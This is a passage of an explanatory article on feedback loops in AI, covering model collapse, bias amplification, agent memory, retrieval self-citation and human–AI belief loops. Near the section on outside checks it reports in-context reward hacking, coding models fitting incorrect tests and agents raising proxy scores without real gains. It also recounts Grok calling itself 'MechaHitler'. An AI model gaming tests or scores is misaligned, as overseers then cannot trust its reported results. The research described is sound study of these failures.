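The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ, which is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. For squared error in the one-line model, γ and L are equal, and the condition is that the gain is between −1 and 1.

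Curvature matters because a shallow minimum moves a long way when the data shift slightly. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss has no curvature, and retraining jumps between the two ends of the allowed range forever, however small the model's influence. In another, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 otherwise, like a road that clogs as soon as an app recommends it. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. No stable point exists, though always predicting a half would give a quarter of the squared error that retraining does.

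### When the model's influence is large

Hardt showed in July 2026 that retraining can converge even if the model's influence is much stronger than everything else in the data. The result requires a stable signal f* with strength α. When the operator deploys the predictions f(t), the average outcome for each item is αf* + βf(t), where β is the strength of the feedback.

The operator fits the next model by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation, and its usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting noise. If an item's average outcome is m, the new prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression is zero when (1 + δ)a = m, so the penalty divides every prediction by 1 + δ:

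f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

At a fixed point, f(t+1) and f(t) are the same, so (1 + δ)f = αf* + βf. Solving for f gives

f = αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Each round multiplies the remaining gap to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), which is the loop gain with the penalty in place. The gain is below 1 if δ > β − 1, however strong the positive feedback is. The fixed point is then a positive multiple of the stable signal. Hardt describes this as converging to the signal's direction, meaning that the predictions rank items in the right order although their values are off.

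Suppose song A has a stable signal of 110 plays a week and song B has 100, but the first model predicts 100 plays for A and 300 for B. The feedback strength is 1.5, so each predicted play leads to 1.5 real plays through promotion. The predictions then develop as follows.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 260 | 550 | 130 | 275 |
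| 2 | 500 | 925 | 153 | 256 |
| 5 | 2,210 | 3,597 | 192 | 224 |
| 10 | 18,233 | 28,633 | 213 | 206 |
| Settles at | never | never | 220 | 200 |

Without the penalty, both predictions grow without limit and B keeps a lead of more than 50 per cent. With the penalty, A, the better song, overtakes B in the ninth round. But the penalty also makes the predictions less accurate, and they settle at half the true figures. When the model predicts 220 plays for A, for example, the song gets 110 + 1.5 × 220 = 440.

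The penalty also helps when gains differ between songs. In the one-line model, the two equally good songs with gains of 0.8 and 0.9 settled at 500 and 1,000 plays. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at about 83 and 91, so the second song's lead shrinks from 100 per cent to about 9 per cent.

If only the ranking matters, the operator can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the angle between the predictions and the stable signal then shrinks to zero for any positive β, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most β/(α + β). If feedback is nine times as strong as quality, that factor is 0.9, and the tangent falls to a tenth of its initial value in about 22 rounds.

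All of this requires a stable signal. If α is zero, the penalty shrinks every prediction toward zero, and rescaling keeps the predictions in whatever order the first model gave them.

The result also assumes that outcomes rise in proportion to the prediction. (Hardt extends it to some curved responses, such as click probabilities, if the loss matches the curve.) A ranked list breaks this assumption, because the bonus for first place doesn't depend on the size of the prediction. If a large bonus keeps a weaker song in first place, the penalty divides its prediction and its rival's by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

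Finally, every item has to keep appearing in the data. The theorem still holds if the model changes how often people see an item, but not if it removes the item entirely. The restaurant recommender broke this condition, and the police software came close. Hardt's result therefore applies best to platforms that keep showing every item to at least one person.

### Bias in labels that models wrote

Models also influence their training data directly, by writing some of it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that tags photos. In each round, people tag m new photos by hand and let the current model tag k more, and the developer then retrains on all the tags so far. Suppose the model's tags are never more than c more biased than the tags it was trained on, where bias could mean, for example, too large a share of women tagged as nurses. If c doesn't grow as the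 dataset does, the model's bias never exceeds

c × (m + k)/m

The formula comes from finding the level at which bias stops rising. If the existing tags have a bias of B, the hand-made tags have none and the model's tags have a bias of B + c, so the new tags have an average bias of (B + c) × k/(m + k). This average equals the existing bias when B is ck/m, and the model's own bias is then ck/m + c. The loop gain is k/(m + k), the model's share of the new tags. If the model writes half of them, its bias can reach 2c, and if it writes 80 per cent, 5c.

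The size of c depends on what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely answer tags all of them as nurses. This minimizes errors but raises the proportion tagged as nurses from two-thirds to 100 per cent. If the model instead tags a random two-thirds as nurses, it makes more errors but keeps the proportion the same. Models whose outputs resemble samples from their training data therefore have a small c and amplify imbalances in the data only slightly.

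Taori and Hashimoto tested this with three kinds of data:

- In a set of small images in which half showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, with the model writing 80 per cent of new labels. The classifier gave only its top answer, but classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly often reproduce its proportions anyway.
- In photos of activities where about 70 per cent of the people were labelled female, the first model already said "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95 per cent when the model wrote half of the new labels and 97 per cent when it wrote 80 per cent. In activities where most people were labelled male, the bias grew in the other direction.
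- The language model GPT-2 completed sentences over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the more probable ones, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The beam search result exceeded the bound. The researchers had estimated c from the first model alone, with no guarantee that it would stay that small. Amplification wasn't always harmful. The first beam search model's text was less toxic than its training data, and the loop reduced toxicity further.

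### How rare cases disappear

Random sampling prevents the nurse problem, but it causes another if each model learns only from the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in its data. By late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

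Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences by its predecessor and copies their frequencies perfectly. The chance that the first batch contains no mention of the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one will mention the disease. The chance that mentions of it have disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten.

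As in the Pólya urn, the disease's share stays the same on average from one generation to the next. But the urn keeps its old balls, whereas here each batch replaces the last, so the random steps never get smaller and the share keeps changing until it reaches zero or 100 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues prove that one case must eventually make up all the data, and that each case's chance of doing so equals its original frequency. Similarly, they prove that the width of a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples shrinks to zero.

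Besides sampling, errors can come from a model that is too simple to represent its data or a training procedure that favours some solutions over others. Each generation inherits these errors and adds its own.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, which is lower for better models. Perplexity was 34 after training on the real text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained without any of it. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, the damage was minor. The models generated text with beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found to amplify biases much more than sampling does, so some of the decline probably came from beam search rather than from retraining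 itself.

### Keeping the old data

Developers seldom throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding each new batch to everything before it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell, although every new batch was synthetic, meaning that a model had written it. The larger dataset was not the main reason, since models still got worse when a growing dataset consisted only of the latest model's text. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether models stay close to their starting data, not to human writing.)

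The paper explains the difference with a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to labels from earlier ones. Every round of labelling adds new noise. With replacement, each round adds the same amount to the squared error, so the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data, so it adds 1/i² times the first model's error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

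A model can lose rare cases even when its error stays bounded. When the researchers trained image models on photos of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. Later models still varied major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model that accumulates synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

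Whether accumulation works also depends on the type of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that it works for a broad class of models, even as the real share of the data approaches zero, if each batch is large enough. The required batch size grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, that no parameter setting rules out an outcome another allows, and that the data contain some information about every parameter. They also construct models that break these conditions but still learn well from real data. In one case, the first model is excellent, but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even with all the original data still in the training set. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

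### How much fresh data is enough

Without fresh data, accumulation can only limit the damage. Web data usually contain some new human writing mixed with synthetic text, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out what happens when a model treats both alike. They studied a bell curve in any number of dimensions, refitted each round to all the data so far.

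The estimate converges to the truth exactly when a sum over the training rounds grows without limit. Each round's term is the fraction of the new batch that is real, multiplied by the batch's share of the dataset so far. With batches of equal size, the share of batch t is about 1/t. If a tenth of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimate converges. The real fraction can even shrink toward zero if it does so very slowly, but if it shrinks like 1/√t, the sum stays finite and some error is permanent. Hardt derives the same criterion for an idealised language model that has unlimited data in each round.

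"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Once more than half of the new data is synthetic, progress slows sharply:

| Synthetic share of new data | How the squared error falls with total data N | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 75% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 90% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 99% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | does not fall | none is enough |

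In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, when 90 per cent of the data was synthetic, the error rose by a quarter before it began to fall. With a share that high, a perfect detector of synthetic data would greatly improve the estimate. In a dataset of a million samples, 90 to 95 per cent of them synthetic, the estimate from the full mixture would have been only about as accurate as one from a thousandth of the real samples. When the synthetic share is below half, the benefit of detection has a fixed limit.

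Hardt's version shows a drawback of keeping old data. Suppose the first model has some error, and a tenth of each new batch is real. If the operator trains only on the newest batch, each round removes a tenth of the error, and 12 per cent is left after 20 rounds. If the operator keeps everything, and each batch is as large as the original dataset, 77 per cent is left. With unlimited data there is no sampling noise to reduce, so keeping old data only preserves old errors. Real training sets are finite, so an operator has to weigh the reduction in sampling noise against the errors that old data preserve.

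Fresh data also can't fully correct an error that every generation repeats. In Taori and Hashimoto's bound, the final bias depends on c regardless of the number of rounds. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step. Even with a fixed share of real data in each round, the error from stopping this process early is enough by itself to make successive models drift away from the real distribution. Turgeman and Tirer avoid the problem because their model has exactly the same form as their data. When they trained a diffusion model on small photos, later models produced better images than the first at every share of real data they tried, but at high synthetic shares the improvement eventually stopped.

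These differences explain much of the disagreement over how serious collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Barzilai and Shamir point out that one well-known result of this kind, by Dohmatob and colleagues, involves no loop, because the study mixes in labels from a fixed, inferior source and measures the harm once. Researchers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only if errors keep growing over the rounds, while others count any lasting loss of variety.

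Some of the more hopeful claims also use a weak definition of collapse, as a loss of variety in the output, so a model can avoid collapse and still be wrong about the world. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from outside may be enough to prevent collapse. According to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, outside data keep the output sufficiently varied, but the finding applies to a specific set of models unlike realistic neural networks.

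By late 2026, researchers broadly agreed that the outcome of retraining on synthetic data depends on the conditions under which it is done. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the determining factors as the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data the developer keeps, and how the training set grows.

### Training around synthetic text

If developers can't separate synthetic text from real text, they can still change how a model learns from the mixture. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, observe that a model is more confident about text it wrote than about text it has never seen. In training, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of one) and learns from its error. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. The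 model then learns mainly from text it predicts less confidently, which is more likely to be human and to contain rare cases.

The researchers tested the method on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the entire dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text therefore fell from 100 per cent to about 15 per cent. This is harsher than ordinary accumulation because no human text survives from earlier stages. Models trained with the method tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The work later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) covered it for a general audience and noted that the method delays collapse but doesn't eliminate it.

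The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. In the paper's bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variety, but at 0.80 the variety could grow without limit. Methods of this kind also affect a model's confidence in its answers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied a related method, focal loss, which gives less weight to confident predictions instead of ignoring them. Focal loss left a self-trained model underconfident, though a single adjustment to the model's output probabilities largely corrected this. The same paper cites a proof that filtering synthetic data by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse, and another study in which selection sped up collapse because the selected data were biased.

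## How systems amplify their own outputs without retraining

Even without retraining, a language model can be in a feedback loop if its earlier answers end up in its context, the text it receives along with a question. If q is the question and M is the stored text that the model reads, each round has two steps:

y(t) = f(q, M(t))

M(t+1) = M(t) plus y(t)

Here y(t) is the answer, and f is the model with its fixed weights. Outputs can persist in four places:

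| Place | What the system writes | What it reads back | What gets favoured | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Its answers so far | All of them, until someone clears them | The existing pattern | A slip in one step |
| Agent memory | Records of past tasks, or rules based on them | A few records or rules | Those that resemble the new task | Failed attempts and over-general rules |
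| Retrieval database | Documents and posts | Search results or a sample | Direct, complete answers | Omissions and false statements |
| Public web | Posts and articles, which people may copy | Search results | Pages that rank well | Jokes and false claims out of context |

### Pictures and captions

In the simplest loop of this kind, each output replaces the last, so no store of outputs builds up. In a study published in January 2026, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau linked a model that generates images from text to one that captions images. Each caption became the prompt for the next image. The images soon converged on a few stock themes, such as cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, according to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026). This happened regardless of how varied the starting prompts were or how much randomness the researchers allowed. One run began with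 a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a formal room with nobody in it.

Any chain like this tends to lose its starting point. Each image depends only on the latest caption, so a detail that one caption omits is gone unless the image model happens to supply it again. Suppose the captions leave out people in 20 per cent of the images that contain them, and the image model adds people to 2 per cent of the scenes whose captions mention none. If p(t) is the chance that image t contains people, then

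p(t+1) = 0.02 + 0.78p(t)

This is the one-line model with a gain of 0.78. It settles at about 9 per cent, and after 20 rounds the starting prompt changes the figure by less than one percentage point. The constant 0.02 comes from the image model's tendencies, so nothing outside the loop provides a stable signal, and the images drift toward whatever the two models most readily produce.

Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, accepts that people translating back and forth between images and text would lose details too. A chain of human painters and describers would therefore be a useful baseline. Elgammal also concludes that AI-induced cultural stagnation is "already happening", which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The experiment established that outputs can become generic without retraining. But it ran without human intervention, and a person who types a new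 prompt adds outside input.

### Mistakes in the context

In a conversation or a long task, a model's earlier answers usually stay in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether mistakes in those answers lead the model to make more. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model looked up a given word's number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

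A model that was right in 99 per cent of turns throughout would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. In the experiment, accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the context could explain this, the researchers replaced the history with correct answers or a chosen proportion of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history but did worse the more errors it contained. Because the researchers controlled the history, this is good evidence that the errors themselves reduced accuracy.

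Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the likeliest way will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Making models larger did not remove the effect, and telling them to check their answers did not remove it entirely. Deleting earlier turns reduced it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

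The difficulty of each step also affects accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a counter that a model writes out and reads back at every step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, because each step only required adding one.

### Agents that copy their own records

Many agents save records of finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). The agents mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

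Copying helps if the stored output is right. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time when it retrieves a correct record and 20 per cent of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. If q is the share of its records that are correct, its success rate is

0.2 + 0.6q

With only correct records, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if it stores every attempt, a fifth of its new records are wrong at first. Those records cause more failures, which it also stores, so the success rate and the share of correct records both drift toward 50 per cent. The loop gain is 0.6, which is the difference in success rate between using a correct example and using a wrong one.

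Xiong and colleagues observed this kind of drift in the driving agent. They compared the agent with an open-loop baseline, which retrieved records of the same tasks but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The baseline therefore never retrieved the agent's mistakes. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened as the memory grew.

Some agents also store general rules that they derive from their records. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a wrong rule could come back after it is deleted. The rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the action goes into the records, and the agent later derives the same rule from them. They call this error reproduction. Their remedy is to keep the records but write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards.

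They compared keeping and discarding the guidance in four settings, and discarding it gave a higher success rate on new tasks in all four. The largest gain was from 27 to 55 per cent, for the model Llama-4-Scout, and the smallest was from 93 to 96 per cent, for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both on household tasks in a text-based simulation. These results are good reasons not to store rules, but they don't prove that wrong rules lead to more wrong rules, because a stored rule can do harm just by being read. In another test, the researchers gave their agent a fixed set of rules that GPT-5.5 had screened. The agent's success rate on a simulated shopping site fell from 56 to 44 per cent, even though no new rules could be added.

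Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for reproduction more directly by tracing each rule's ancestry. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points. The researchers treat this result as an association because differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern. If a rule concerns a hard type of task, the agent will retrieve it and its descendants mostly on hard tasks, so all of them will look harmful.

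### Answers that come back as sources

Chatbots that search the web use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when those documents include articles based on the model's own answers. They started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model wrote ten answers from its sources and expanded one or more of them into articles. In one version, a new article replaced one of the original pages each round. In the most realistic version, one new article per round joined a pool and competed with the original pages in a search.

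For comparison questions, such as which video games are best, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same items. For other questions, the two answers in every pair they sampled had to paraphrase each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 80 per cent ended in collapse. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the share of comparison questions with collapsed answers rose from 3 to 88 per cent when articles replaced pages one at a time, and from 2 to 77 per cent in the search version. Answers did not collapse in control runs without the model's own articles.

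As with the Pólya urn, the result was stable within a run but hard to predict. Nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers ended with different sets of names. In a run about video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and none of the last ten.

After a single article replaced one of the five to ten original pages, 23 per cent of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29 per cent when articles replaced all the pages at once. The model cited its own articles 39 per cent of the time, other AI-written pages 9 per cent and human-written pages 7 per cent. Quality explained only part of the difference. Among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model cited its own 38 per cent of the time and the original pages 13 per cent.

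Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own content or style. But each article also began as an answer to the exact question and drew on the other sources, so it may be the most complete source no matter who wrote it. Collapse was faster when the search returned longer excerpts, which fits this second explanation. Testing a model on articles written by a different model would help to tell the two explanations apart. New writing by people would probably weaken the loop, but the simulated web received none.

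Models that read from and write to the same store may converge on each other. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three small models from American, Chinese and French companies shared a store that started with 20 posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the store, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects and added one of them to the store. After 60 rounds, the models had written nine in ten of the posts.

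To measure convergence, the researchers turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. They averaged each model's 40 lists, calculated the distance between each pair of averages, and combined these distances into one figure, which fell from over 20 to about 5. At first, one model wrote about interest rates and another about adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three predicted continued or growing mainstream adoption in nearly the same words.

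Wang, Pang and colleagues explain the convergence with a simplified mathematical model in which each participant moves part of the way toward the average of the shared store each round. Because they all move toward the same average, the difference between any two shrinks to about 37 per cent of its previous size.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a feedback loop because it lacks an open-loop baseline. Each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 by the end, and large random samples from the same store resemble each other more than small ones do. The models' answers might therefore have become more alike even if people had written all the new posts. The experiment also used only one question.

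Search software can favour synthetic pages before a model reads anything. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 search queries. For each query, they gradually added 20 pages that a language model had written by blending the originals and working in search keywords. Once all 20 were added, synthetic pages made up 67 per cent of the pool but about 80 per cent of the top ten results, both with a standard keyword-based ranking method and with one that used a language model.

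Between 68 and 71 per cent of the final answers were correct throughout, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in sources. The experiment measures only one step of a feedback loop, because Yu and colleagues did not feed the answers back into the pool. That step also depends on what the pages contain. When the added pages contained deliberate falsehoods, they took up to 24 per cent of the top places under keyword ranking but almost none under ranking by the language model.

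### Grok's search for its own name

An AI system that searches the web can find its own earlier outputs after people spread them online. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, and xAI then deleted the posts (PinkNews, *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself*, 2025). A week later, xAI said that when users asked its model Grok 4 for its surname, the model had none and searched the internet. The searches found a viral meme "where it called itself 'MechaHitler,'" according to the company's statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

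By xAI's own account, Grok's posts became a meme and the meme became a source for Grok, which completed one pass through the loop. This does not show amplification, because xAI did not suggest that the new answers made the meme more common. xAI responded by changing Grok's standing instructions, telling it not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching when asked about its own identity. If Grok complied, this would break the loop for those questions.

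The statement also described a way one person could influence many answers. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Under the new instructions, it was not to rely on those views or on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

No one knows how often chatbots retrieve their own words. Druck and Smith used a detector to classify the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. The share it labelled as partly or wholly AI-written rose from 39 per cent in January 2026 to 43 per cent in June. The detector can't identify which model wrote a page, and it would also miss an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot what to say.

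### Loops with an outside check

An agent that learns from its own records can improve if something other than the agent decides which records to keep. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies, starting from the same memory each time:

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every attempt | 13% | 32% | 60% |
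| Attempts that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Attempts that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The figures are success rates. Storing everything was never better than storing nothing, and the strict comparison was best for all three agents. The comparison stood in for a human reviewer, as a test suite (automatic checks that run the code) can in software development.

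In the earlier example, storing every attempt pulls the agent's success rate down toward 50 per cent. If a test keeps every correct attempt and rejects four-fifths of the wrong ones, the rate settles at about 77 per cent instead. The test helps because its verdict depends on the task rather than on what the agent has done before. A judge that is prone to the same errors as the agent helps much less, because it approves the mistakes the agent tends to repeat.

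A poor judge can make an agent less accurate. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had often led to bad results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent when they used the correct answers to judge those results, but fell from 61 to 53 per cent when they used a language model.

Within a single context, a model can also drift away from what the user wanted by revising its work to satisfy flawed feedback. Pan and colleagues described this as in-context reward hacking in 2024. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) associates it with loops in which the same model writes and judges the work, but a separate judge does not always prevent it. When researchers gave coding models incorrect test cases in *COBALT* (2026), even recent models often adapted their code to fit them.

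Even a correct test usually measures only part of what the operator wants, and the difference matters more as the system makes more attempts. *SpecBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly revise code to improve a score that was easy to calculate. After 10 steps, 26 per cent of runs showed a better score without a better result on the real task, and after 100 steps, 58 per cent did. An operator who puts a test inside the loop therefore also needs a second test whose results never reach the agent.

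## How AI systems and people's beliefs reshape each other

If a chatbot or news feed changes what people think, and its operator then trains it on what they ask, click and write, the system learns from data it helped produce. This loop has two links, one from outputs to beliefs and one from beliefs back to outputs, and its gain is the product of their strengths. A chatbot that persuades millions of people but never learns from them is not in such a loop, because the second link is missing. Experiments have mostly measured the first link, while mathematical models show what could happen when both links operate for a long time.

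### How a classifier passed on a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which a bias passed from people to a classifier and then to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. When an image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers judged new sets, half of which were sadder, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

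The classifier amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When unsure, it tended to give the more common label, like the model that tagged every woman in a hospital photo as a nurse. The researchers tested this by shifting two other sets of labels toward "more sad" by three percentage points. When trained on the otherwise accurate set, the classifier also had a three-point bias, but when trained on the otherwise random set, it answered "more sad" every time.

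New participants then judged faces, saw another answer for the same set of faces and could change their own. The researchers varied both the source of that other answer and what they told participants about its source, with 50 people in each condition. The table gives the share of "more sad" among the answers participants gave before seeing the other one.

| Source of the other answer | What participants were told | First block | Last block |
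|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 51% | 61% |
| Classifier | A person | 51% | 55% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% |
| People | A person | No significant change from 51% | No significant change from 51% |

In the first condition, the figure rose from 50 per cent beforehand to an average of 56 per cent over all blocks, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations. The classifier's stronger bias and the label "AI" both contributed. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with what they knew was an AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with a person.

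One pass through the classifier roughly doubled the bias, from 3 percentage points in the first group to 6 in the last. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on the last group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. We also don't know how long it lasted in the participants.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate algorithm reduced the size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points (0.32 standard deviations). Participants gave their estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they had learned from earlier trials rather than copied its answer. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had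 influenced them more.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise, and the difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations.

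### Learning from a personalised feed

A recommender can also distort beliefs by narrowing what people see, even if it gives no false answers. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) asked people to learn eight categories of imaginary, crystal-like aliens. SciTechDaily reports 346 participants, while Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports 343, of whom 200 were in the final analysis.

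Each alien had six features hidden behind grey boxes, and most participants could choose which boxes to open. If a participant had opened a particular box k times in n trials, the algorithm estimated the chance that they would open it next time as (k + 1)/(n + 2). It used these estimates to predict how many boxes the person would open for each of 32 aliens, then picked randomly from the top 12, giving aliens with higher predictions a greater chance of selection. The design imitates a video site that recommends whatever people are most likely to watch. Over 128 trials, participants whose aliens the algorithm picked saw a narrower range of categories and opened fewer boxes.

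Two other groups learned without the algorithm. A control group had to look at every feature. A group of "active learners" could skip features as freely as the personalised groups could, which makes it close to an open-loop baseline. In a later test, the personalised groups confused the categories more than the control group did, while the evidence leaned toward no difference between the active learners and the control group. So the freedom to skip features was probably not enough to cause the confusion.

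The supplement reports Bayes factors, which measure the strength of evidence rather than the size of an effect. In two of the three sets of categories, the observed confusion was 4 to 30 times as likely if personalisation distorted learning as if it made no difference. For accuracy, the Bayes factors were only 1.4 to 10. In the third set, the evidence favoured no difference by about three to one, but even the control group kept confusing those categories.

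Participants in the personalised groups were often confident in wrong answers, especially for kinds of alien they had rarely or never seen. This could strengthen a feedback loop outside the laboratory, since people who think they understand a subject have little reason to look beyond their feed.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that feedback between chatbots and their users will eventually lead whole populations to hold false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They support this with a formal model, a simulation and data from real conversations.

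In the model, one chatbot and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user takes a new, noisy measurement and receives the chatbot's estimate, and the chatbot receives the users' estimates. The users and the chatbot combine estimates by weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The chatbot multiplies the precision that each user reports by a, and users multiply the chatbot's by b. A value of 1 means full trust, and lower values mean less trust.

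The users' mistake is to treat the chatbot as an independent source when its estimate already contains their own. They count their evidence twice, the chatbot learns from their inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further. One trip round the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

(N − 1)ab

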